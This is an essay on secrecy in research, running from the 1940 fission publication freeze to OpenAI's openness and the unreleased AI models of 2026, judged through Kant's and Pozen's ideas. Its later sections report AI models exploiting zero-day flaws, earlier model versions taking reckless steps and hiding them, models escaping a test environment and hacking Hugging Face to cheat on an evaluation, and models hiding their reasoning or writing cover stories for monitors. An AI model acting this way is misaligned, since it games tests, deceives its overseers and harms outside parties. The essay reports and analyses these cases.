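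In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to withhold his paper, but in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

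Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined the National Academy of Sciences and chaired a subcommittee on uranium publications. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Within a few weeks it controlled American publication on fission, and no government official took part.

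The second attempt succeeded for several reasons. Breit worked through a few editors, so he did not have to persuade each laboratory. He promised to print the papers eventually with their original dates and a note of thanks, so authors risked less by waiting. Because of the war, the scientists most likely to break the agreement, those in France, Britain and Germany, had stopped publishing on fission after September 1939. By June 1940 France had fallen, and the news changed opinions in America too. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan.

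### What the silence gave away

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck. In 1942, he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary article, he came across recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to do the same. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a claim that the American physicist Herbert York recorded from the Soviet scientist Igor Golovin. Golovin said the lack of any American response to Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way.

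These are popular or second-hand accounts, and the silence was not the only evidence. Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work by the time the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943. The idea of a Soviet bomb was not new either. In February 1941 the physicist V. A. Maslov had written to the defence commissar about military uses of atomic energy. In *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, Maslov (1941) acknowledged drawing on research papers published mostly abroad. But Flerov's inference was sound, because fission had been one of the busiest topics in physics and the sudden silence of so many authors needed an explanation.

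The Americans meant their programme to be a deep secret, one whose existence outsiders do not suspect. The empty journals made it a shallow secret for Flerov, because he now knew there was something to ask about. He still did not know what the secret was, and he could not learn from the journals that graphite would work.

Flerov understood why fission papers had stopped appearing because he was a specialist. An ordinary American would have noticed nothing, so the censorship alerted the Soviet Union, which became the main rival after the war, and left American voters uninformed. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, described a similar problem in 1945 when he told President Truman that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

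The same could happen in AI if a company that regularly published on some technique stopped without explanation. Engineers at rival companies would probably notice within weeks, but legislators might never notice. Silence is a weaker signal from a company that has published little.

### Two readings

On one reading, the physicists showed responsible restraint. They hid particular findings from a dangerous enemy, told their own government repeatedly, and gained little by it. When Szilard joined the government-funded project in November 1940, his salary was $4,000 a year, set deliberately low in case the work came to nothing. He had also proposed a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications. He kept an interest in patents, but secrecy delayed his American patent on chain reactions, which the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) told him would issue once the government declassified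 it.

The other reading is that a handful of people settled a public question among themselves. Fermi deferred to a democratic decision among three physicists. Breit's committee did not answer to any elected official. Newspapers had discussed uranium bombs in 1939, so the public could have debated whether to build them, but the censorship withheld much of the information needed for an informed debate. Congress was hardly involved, although Briggs dissolved an advisory group in June 1940 because he feared a congressional investigation if the government spent heavily on the advice of recent immigrants and the project failed.

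The first reading fits the papers of 1940 better. Publishing the carbon figure would have given it to Germany as well as to American citizens, few of whom could have used it. The second fits what followed. Physicists could delay an article, but they had no authority to decide whether a country should build such a weapon. They took that question to an elected president, but it never reached the voters. Wellerstein describes how control of secrecy passed between 1939 and 1943 from individual scientists to journals, then to civilian officials and finally to the army. Those who began the secrecy expected it to be temporary, but much of it became permanent.

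### Can an AI developer claim the same excuse?

A frontier developer could adopt the same policy, hiding a dangerous capability from rivals while telling a government. This is better than telling nobody, since the government can then prepare and may be able to stop the developer from using the model. But the fission precedent excuses much less of what AI companies do, because their circumstances differ from the scientists' in several ways.

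A company that keeps a model off the market gives up revenue, which counts in its favour. But it can still use the model internally and may profit from the secret, whereas Turner could do nothing with his unpublished paper except wait. A company that gains from delay may be sincere about the danger, but its own judgement is weak evidence that the delay is necessary. It can also advertise impressive results while withholding worrying ones, which the censored physicists could not do.

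Breit's committee circulated sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers, so American laboratories could continue to build on one another's work. An AI company's rivals, by contrast, are often firms in the same country, and it shares its methods with none of them. Hiding the details of a cyberweapon from a hostile state resembles the 1940 case, but hiding a research method from a domestic competitor is ordinary trade secrecy and doesn't need a national security justification.

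Szilard also chose which officials to tell, going first to the Navy and then to the president through a well-connected economist. But he was trying to get more of the government involved, and no agency was his customer. An AI developer could brief a department that buys its models and leave out the regulator, or tell a sympathetic adviser and no legislator. Briggs's handling of the British report shows that a single official may fail to pass on a secret even without acting in bad faith. The excuse would be much stronger if the company told several bodies, including one outside the executive branch, and did not choose which ones. Compulsory reporting to government would determine by law which bodies are told.

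AI developers could easily copy Breit's promise to publish later with the original dates by filing a dated record of a new capability with a public body, which would release it once the danger had passed. Breit's colleagues meant their secrecy to be temporary, but a company may profit from keeping its record closed, so someone else would have to decide when to release it.

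## OpenAI's retreat from openness, tested by Kant's publicity principle

The physicists who stopped publishing in 1940 did so because of a war and promised to print the withheld papers later, but OpenAI became secretive in peacetime. It began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that encouraged its researchers to publish, and by 2023 it would not tell outsiders how it had built its best model. Trade secret law allows this. But OpenAI hired staff and accepted donations while presenting itself as open, so it matters what its founders privately expected to do. In 1795 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a relevant test, the publicity principle, under which an action is wrong if the rule behind it could not be made public.

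### The founding promise and the email

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that did not need to earn a financial return. It said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. This did not oblige researchers to publish, and the founders did not say they would release everything, so the promise was looser than it sounded. Fortune (2015) quoted the passage the same day and presented the new laboratory as a response to research guided by commercial interests.

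Three weeks later Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, a co-chair of OpenAI and one of its donors. Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI, which means releasing it for anyone to use and modify, would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from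 the record of Musk's later lawsuit, including Hassabis's name, which had been redacted from earlier copies.

The public did not see the email for eight years. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its founding purpose, and on 5 March OpenAI (2024) published the email to show that he had known and agreed. The quotation in the body of that post stops just before the clause about recruitment, but OpenAI also released the full text. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from it that the company's openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic.

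OpenAI had announced the retreat itself much earlier. In its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it currently published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in the future. Anyone who joined after that could have known. The founders' expectation therefore stayed private for at most about twenty-seven months.

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it still disclosed the model's size and the mixture of texts used to train it. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld both, along with the hardware, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited safety and competition, though the Charter had not mentioned competition as a reason for publishing less.

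### What the lawsuit added

Emails disclosed through the lawsuit show that the founders discussed both hiring and the limits of openness before the launch. The collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a June 2015 message in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, but he proposed no check on withholding technology.

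Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted answers for a fact checker at the magazine *Wired*, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman wanted to say that doing so was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous, and Musk approved. Less than three months after Sutskever's email, Brockman was ready to tell the public that OpenAI might become less open, but he did not mention recruitment.

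At the trial in April 2026, Musk testified that "open" had stood for "open source" (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). This is hard to reconcile with his "Yup" ten years earlier. His lawyer told the jury that OpenAI's founding charter required it to open-source its technology (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). OpenAI's side replied that it had publicly removed the open-source aim from its legal documents in 2022 to avoid speeding up its competitors.

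The jury never settled that dispute. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jurors found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer had also pointed out that two state attorneys general oversee how the company's foundation uses its assets, but nobody at the trial identified an outside body that could have ordered OpenAI to publish a training method.

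### The pretraining figures of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its internal scores for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company had kept these scores private for years, until its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. OpenAI calculates log-perplexity by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, then averaging the results over text that the model did not train on. A lower score means better predictions. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37 per cent, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

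GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know which. His graph also shows progress accelerating steeply in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and computing power and less to automation.

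The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the perplexity score hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply. Outsiders could not have learned this from benchmark results, which mix the effects of pretraining with those of everything a company does to a model afterwards. The score leaves out that later work, so it is an incomplete measure of what a model can do.

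Pachocki did not disclose the training data, the computing power or the new algorithms. But he did release scores that developers usually guard as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. He admitted that the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Microsoft soon published a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its own models, using its access to OpenAI's test set and splitting text into tokens the same way. Anthropic had not followed, and thezvi suspects that securities rules after its stock market listing were one obstacle.

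### Kant's two formulas

Kant set out the publicity principle in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, an essay on relations between states. According to its better-known negative formula, actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the rule a person acts on, including its purpose.

A few pages later, Kant added an affirmative formula, under which a maxim that can achieve its purpose only by being made public is consistent with both right and politics (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Publicity*). He reasoned that a plan that needs the public's trust to work must fit with what the public wants.

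The negative formula applies to the rule, not to the facts kept secret under it. Teachers keep exam questions secret until the day of the exam, but they can tell everyone that they do so, and the exam still works. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) adds that the test is hypothetical and does not require actual disclosure, so someone can apply it privately. They write down the rule and its purpose, suppose that everyone affected has read it, and ask whether the purpose could still succeed.

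### Withholding recipes from rivals

In 2023, OpenAI announced that it would not explain how it had trained GPT-4. The announcement did not help competitors learn its methods, so a policy of withholding training methods from rivals still works when made public, as Kant's principle requires. Rivals could also accept the policy, since they keep their own methods secret.

But the rule covers only recipes for building models. A rival can learn from a log-perplexity score how well a model predicts text, but very little about how to build one. A company that hides such scores is hiding its position in the race, and it needs a separate justification for that. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, argues that OpenAI's release shows the scores cannot be very commercially sensitive. This goes a little too far, because OpenAI acknowledged a downside and another company might lose more. Still, the release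 makes it hard to claim that any developer must hide every measure of its progress to protect its methods.

### Openness as a way to hire

If OpenAI had told every applicant in 2016 that it was sharing its research to help it hire, and that it meant to share less once the work became important, someone who wanted to work in permanently open science would probably have discounted the offer or gone elsewhere. The rule "we let people think we will share because it helps us hire" works only on people who don't know it, so it fails Kant's test.

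Such a rule would also have put applicants at a disadvantage. The founders admitted in drafts of the launch post that the pay was lower than what others would offer. In February 2016 Brockman noted that one founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus some stock. The researcher may have had many reasons to accept OpenAI's lower pay, but people in his position had an interest in knowing how long the openness would last.

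It is less clear that OpenAI acted on this rule. Sutskever's remark about recruitment is the best evidence that it did, since he gave no other reason for sharing everything. But the record also fits a milder rule: publish while it is safe, gain recruits as a result, and publish less later. OpenAI could have told applicants this openly, since many researchers would value a few years of free publication even if they knew it would end. Brockman's draft for *Wired* suggests that he saw no need to hide the reservation. TheWrap's claim that openness was a recruiting tactic is therefore plausible, but the emails cannot prove it. The founders did advertise more openness than at least some of them expected to maintain, which could have misled applicants even if nobody planned it.

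### Hiding a lead until nobody can challenge it

No document from the lawsuit shows OpenAI adopting the rule "we hide our lead until it is too large to be challenged", and its release of the pretraining scores suggests that it did not. The rule is still worth testing against Kant's principle because it describes what critics of secret AI development fear most.

A developer that announced this rule early would defeat it. Rivals would work faster or combine their efforts, and governments could demand access or restrict the company while they still had the means. Kant discussed a very similar case, in which a large state believes it must absorb a smaller one whose territory divides its own. The large state cannot publish this maxim, because small states would unite in time to resist or other powers would fight over the smaller state. Kant took this as a sign that the maxim is unjust.

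It is hard to know when a company is following such a rule. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, because the companies could not make them safe enough to release. A company can openly state the rule "we keep a model inside until we can control it" without defeating its plan. But an outsider would see the same thing under either rule, a strong model that stays inside the company. Only internal records could show which rule the company was following, and OpenAI's emails became public because one of its founders sued.

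### Writing the rule down

The result of the test depends heavily on how the rule is worded. A developer hiding its lead could describe its rule as "we share information about our models when we judge it responsible", which would pass the test because nobody would object to it. An overly detailed rule can fail the test even when the action it describes is not unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police who plan to raid a local mafia on a particular day. If the rule includes the date, publishing it would ruin the raid.

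The rule being tested must include the purpose that actually explains the conduct and leave out details that do not affect whether the conduct is just. This takes judgement, which the company itself is badly placed to exercise. One check is to ask what the company would have done without its stated reason. If it would have withheld a score even when the score posed no danger, it was not acting on a rule about safety.

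David Luban, an American legal philosopher, considers officials who hide the very policy that permits them to keep secrets. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defended something similar. He thought an action could be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret because ordinary people would misapply it. An AI developer could similarly reason that the public would panic or misunderstand if it knew how fast AI was improving. Luban objects that officials who act like this conceal "the very fact that they have awarded this permission to themselves", which puts their decisions beyond the reach of any established check. On his view, a company may keep secrets, but its criteria for doing so should be public.

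### Which public, and which companies

Kant never says clearly whose reaction counts. In his examples, the people who react are real and have power, such as the neighbours of an aggressive state. The Kant scholar Kevin Davis holds that the standard must be an ideal public of rational agents who demand only that others respect the right of humanity. He also reads the test as both necessary and sufficient for rightness, so any rule this public would accept is just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes that the test is sufficient, because Kant himself called the principle "only negative", a way of recognising injustice.

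Kant's wording supports the encyclopedia's reading. But Davis's ideal public solves a problem with asking only whether publicity would spoil the plan. Luban reports that the philosopher Peter Singer asked why spoiling a plan should count as a moral objection at all. The police raid shows that sometimes it doesn't, but there clearly is a moral objection when people reject a rule because it violates their rights.

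The weakness of an ideal public is that someone has to imagine it. Here that would be the developer, and a company can easily persuade itself that reasonable people would agree with it. Luban thinks the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will face it. This position is more practical for AI companies because actual outsiders do the judging.

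The test may also not apply to companies. Kant wrote it for public right, the law that orders a political community, and companies don't make that law. But his formula covers all actions that affect the rights of others, which is broad enough to include a company's. Even so, the test adds little in many cases. A bakery's secret recipe affects nobody's rights, and ordinary morality already condemns a company that misleads applicants. The test adds most when a company's secret could give it power over people who never dealt with it.

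### The superior power

Kant himself saw the most serious weakness of his publicity principle, warning that a rule which survives publicity is not therefore just, since "no one who has decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans". In discussing rebellion, he argued that a people founding a state could not openly reserve the right to overthrow its ruler, because nobody would then really be in charge. But a ruler with irresistible power can safely announce that he will execute rebels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, as a result, the stronger a despot becomes, the more of his maxims will pass the publicity test.

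If the publicity test depended only on whether disclosure would spoil a plan, a dominant AI developer could pass it by becoming too powerful to stop. While its lead is small, the company cannot admit that it intends to put itself beyond challenge. Once it has a system that no rival or government can match, it can announce that it alone will decide who uses the system. The company would therefore fail the test early on and pass it when it had become most dangerous. Its frankness at that point would not be evidence that it was acting rightly.

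Davis's ideal public would still condemn the announcement, because people who insist on their rights do not give them up just because they lose the means to defend them. For real outsiders, even a complete disclosure is useless if it comes when they can no longer do anything about the lead.

Kant's affirmative formula is harder to exploit in this way, because only plans that need publicity to succeed can pass it, and a company strong enough to ignore everyone needs nobody's agreement. A misleading recruitment slogan doesn't pass just because it needs publicity. The formula tests the maxim behind the slogan, and a plan to mislead people would have to stay hidden.

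The formula suits the other half of Pachocki's essay, in which he proposed that developers agree not to push their models past common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor the models better. Such limits cannot work in secret, because competitors cannot follow a limit without knowing what it is. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that he did not specify which safety milestone would allow developers to go further, or who would verify that they had reached it.

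## Claude Mythos Preview and the unreleased models of 2026

Pachocki's limits would apply to models that companies are still building, and outsiders often don't know these models exist. In 2026 the public learned of several unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that were stronger than any on sale. Anthropic announced one after a leak, and another became known because it helped break into a different company's computers. The American legal scholar David Pozen has proposed a way to compare how deeply such secrets are hidden, which is more useful than asking only whether a company kept one.

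### Six weeks inside Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, to its staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as well beyond anything the company had trained before. Anthropic was worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so it first held a 24-hour internal review, which it had never done before.

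In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. It could do this without human help.

A data leak first revealed Claude Mythos Preview to outsiders nine days before Anthropic confirmed the model on 7 April, according to the developer blog post *Claude Mythos* (2026). The blog is weak evidence for the exact date, but by its account staff had been using the model for about a month before outsiders were meant to know about it. Anthropic's latest Risk Report had covered nothing stronger than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, so a legislator who relied on that report in March would have underestimated how capable the company's models were.

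On 7 April Anthropic also announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, twelve of them according to the blog post, and restricted their use of the model to defensive cybersecurity. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi could think of only one earlier model that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had hesitated because it did not know what effects easily generated text would have on the world, whereas Anthropic was concerned about a specific danger.

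Some outsiders examined the model before the announcement. Anthropic gave it to several groups, including government organisations, to test for risks involving cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The company used their results in its risk assessment, so some officials must have had access before 7 April, though its summary of the testing gives no dates. Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and a clinical psychiatrist also assessed the model. Unless it stated otherwise, Anthropic reported results for the final version with its safeguards in place, but employees had been working with earlier versions.

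Those earlier versions sometimes behaved worse. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online post, quotes a passage of the system card that says Anthropic came to use the model widely, often with more access and less human involvement than it had allowed earlier models. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and a few times earlier versions seemed to hide that they had done so. Anthropic also reported that it found problems in its safety processes only after it had started using the model. It published all this in a system card for a model it was not putting on general sale, which it had also never done before.

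### Models that outsiders discovered through their work

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that OpenAI admitted two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the site to cheat on an evaluation. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of them and says the other is more capable and unreleased. Freedom Bunker reposts commentary and is a weak source, but Mills also attributes the break-in to unreleased models.

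In September OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The next month the company published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). OpenAI may have used the same model in July. Mills mentions both events without connecting them.

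On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge did not say in his note which version of Claude he had used, but Mills later described it as an unreleased research version.

Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. A correct Lean file can still prove something other than the intended theorem, so volunteers also checked the theorem's statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched the expert-vetted version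 in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Anthropic staff soon cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo found no errors in that version, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians still have no conventional written proof to study and that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. But the checks are strong evidence that the theorem is true. They are much weaker evidence about the model, because what is known about the division of labour comes from Alpöge's own account. He wrote that he chose the general approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

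Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026) dates the work from 6 October to 16 November, using a timeline that Alpöge said Claude had compiled. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Alpöge posted the proof the next day. He had asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, and wrote that "there was a constraint to respect". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he did not explain the awkward timing but rejected the cynical reading of it. Mathematicians therefore waited only a few days for the finished proof, and had known since August that Anthropic was using an unreleased Claude on a related problem.

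### The Axios report

Mills's report of 24 November for Axios is the broadest account of what the two companies were still holding back. Her sources described unreleased models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and blamed two developments in training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can also teach it to win the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety rules. Researchers had relied on models' written reasoning to help catch rule-breaking, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

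The insiders disagreed about what to do. Some thought the control problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal would keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently and give outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics. According to Business Today's summary of the report, researchers saw risks even in internal testing and use.

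OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said of the proposal, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In their replies, neither company disputed that it had much stronger models in reserve.

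More than two dozen sources are hard to dismiss, and the mathematical results support the claim that the unreleased models are unusually strong. The claims about control are harder to judge. All the sources are anonymous, Mills published no test results, and nobody quantified "far more powerful". Employees who want training to stop may emphasize the worst cases. Companies can benefit from appearing to be far ahead, although Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in early trading on the day the report appeared.

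### Pozen's measures of depth

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) builds on the distinction between deep and shallow secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work faces a shallow secret and can ask what was said, but if she doesn't know about the meeting, the secret is deep and she has no reason to ask.

Pozen thought that two categories were too few for governments, where the same secret can be deep for voters and shallow for a committee. He instead placed secrets on a scale, using four measures. The first is how many people know that something is hidden, since each of them could leak it or help others work it out. The second is what sorts of people know. A CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader is a shallower secret if lawyers at the Justice Department know of it, because their job is to enforce the law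 and they may object. The third is how much people know, including whether they could find out more. The fourth is how soon they know, because someone who learns of the plot after the killing can no longer influence it.

A secret is deepest on this scale when a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence and outsiders cannot learn about, check or influence what the group does with it. The table applies the measures to the four models, substituting company employees for officials.

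| Unreleased model | How many people knew | What sorts of people | How much outsiders learned | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Many staff from February; the public from late March | Staff, then invited testers and officials, then partners and the public | Its main abilities, test results, some failures and the reason for withholding it | About a month into internal use, through a leak; six weeks, from Anthropic |
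| OpenAI's mathematics model | The public from September | OpenAI staff, then mathematicians and the public | Many of its results, but little about its other abilities | After it had produced the results |
| Claude research version | The public from November | Anthropic staff, then mathematicians and the public | One proof that outsiders could check, but little about its other abilities | Within days of the proof, about six weeks after the work began |
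| OpenAI's model in the Hugging Face break-in | No known outsiders before July | OpenAI staff, then the victim and the public | That it existed and had taken part in an attack | After the harm |

Mythos Preview was a deep secret from the public for about a month. It became a shallow one in April, when everyone could learn that a powerful model existed and why they could not use it. Many people at Anthropic knew about it in March, but they all worked for the same employer and had similar reasons to keep quiet. Government testers also knew about it before the public did, which made the secret less deep. The model that attacked Hugging Face was the deepest secret of the four when it mattered, because Hugging Face learned of it too late to prepare.

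These placings depend on how one describes the secret, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. He gives the example of the atomic bomb. During the Second World War, Americans expected their government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone expected a nuclear one, so the programme was a shallow secret under the general description and a deep one under the specific description. Similarly, anyone who follows the industry knows that AI companies are always working on new models, but in early March 2026 probably few people outside Anthropic knew that one of its models could break into major operating systems by itself. The specific description matters more to anyone who has to protect a computer network.

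### Why depth harms democracy

People who know that something is hidden can demand an explanation. After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the next year. Neither had reason to ask about Mythos Preview in early March. Pozen argues that deep secrets eliminate this kind of oversight rather than merely weaken it, so the public can rely only on the secret-keepers' good faith. thezvi observed that Anthropic could in theory have used the software flaws its model found. Anthropic chose to help defenders instead, but few outsiders could have stopped it from choosing otherwise.

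People who keep deep secrets also don't have to give reasons. Kant would object to this, and Pozen points out that officials may want a secret to be deep because publicity would defeat their purpose.

Hidden policies can also lead people to misread events. When a prime minister dies in a secret plot, Pozen writes, the public thinks the death happened by chance. Hugging Face was in a similar but milder position in July, since it knew about the break-in but could hardly have suspected an unreleased model taking a test at another company. OpenAI didn't know at first either, so it wasn't hiding the attack, but it had kept the model's existence secret.

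Pozen adds that no single group of officials fully represents the public, so a decision has better democratic credentials if different kinds of officials have examined it, even when voters never hear of it. The government testers of Mythos Preview provided a little of this scrutiny. They could report what they found, but Anthropic decided what to do with the model.

Finally, Pozen doubts that voters can rationally agree in advance to secrets so deep that nobody outside could ever learn of them or check them. Voters can sensibly agree to let the government hide the names of its spies, because they know roughly what they are allowing. He compares agreeing to the deeper kind of secrecy to voting to give up the right to vote.

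Pozen also expects deep secrets to come out more dramatically than shallow ones. A dissenter who cannot take a complaint to anyone outside a small circle may see no option but the press. He cites Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer who called the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme. Mills's sources may have had similar reasons, though the law only partly protects such people.

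### Making the decision public

Citizens cannot approve each secret in advance, because telling them would end the secrecy. Pozen takes one response from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). The public can discuss and approve the rules under which officials keep secrets, which Thompson calls second-order publicity. On this view, a secret can be acceptable if the decision to keep it was public. Thompson's standard is therefore stricter than Kant's hypothetical test.

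American officials have worked under such rules, since a published executive order sets out how they may classify documents. Pozen warns that a published rule justifies only the secrets it gives people fair notice of. Americans who accepted military secrecy during the war had not accepted secret radiation experiments on people.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview partly meets Thompson's standard. The company announced that it was restricting the model and explained why, but by then it had been using the model for six weeks, and nobody outside had discussed whether it should. Anthropic also said that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, so readers of the policy could not have predicted from it that the company would hold back a model with these abilities.

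Thompson's standard is also hard to apply to any company. A president who issues a classification order has been elected, and Congress can change the rules by law. When a developer publishes its own rules, people can criticise them, which is valuable, but the public has not approved them and cannot amend them. The nearest equivalent to Thompson's public decision would be a law that sets out what developers may hide and which officials they must tell.

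The proposal to keep the strongest models internal permanently would be more open in one way, since companies could announce the policy before training the models it covers. The public would then know that such models exist. But people would not learn about particular abilities from a general announcement, just as they did not learn about the radiation experiments from a declaration of war. Someone outside the company would still need to know what each new model could do.

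### What carries over to companies

Pozen wrote about governments, and some of his arguments do not fit companies. Citizens can claim information from their government because it acts in their name and spends their taxes, and neither is true of Anthropic. Pozen also rejects the idea that a government owns its information as a private person might, partly because intellectual property exists to encourage competition and creative work. A private company can therefore make a stronger claim to its secrets than a state can, which defeats the argument from consent, at least as it stands.

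The argument about helplessness is harder to dismiss, because the idea of deep secrecy came from private law. Scheppele wrote about disputes between private parties and concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust there too, since vigilance can't protect people who don't know there is anything to look for. Her case is strongest when those people have a plausible claim to the information. A hospital whose computers a model could break into has a good claim to a warning, but not to the method Anthropic used to train the model.

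A carmaker does no wrong by hiding next year's design, but an unreleased AI model can be different. Part of the reason is Pozen's distinction between secret deliberations, such as a meeting nobody knows about, and secret actions that already affect the wider world. A car design is closer to a deliberation, and so is a model in early training. A model that employees use every day with little supervision is closer to an action, and it may be speeding up the company's research. The model that helped attack Hugging Face harmed strangers without ever going on sale. This is a reason to start any duty of disclosure when internal use begins, but not to require companies to announce every internal model. Most pose little danger, and too many notices would make the important ones easy to miss.

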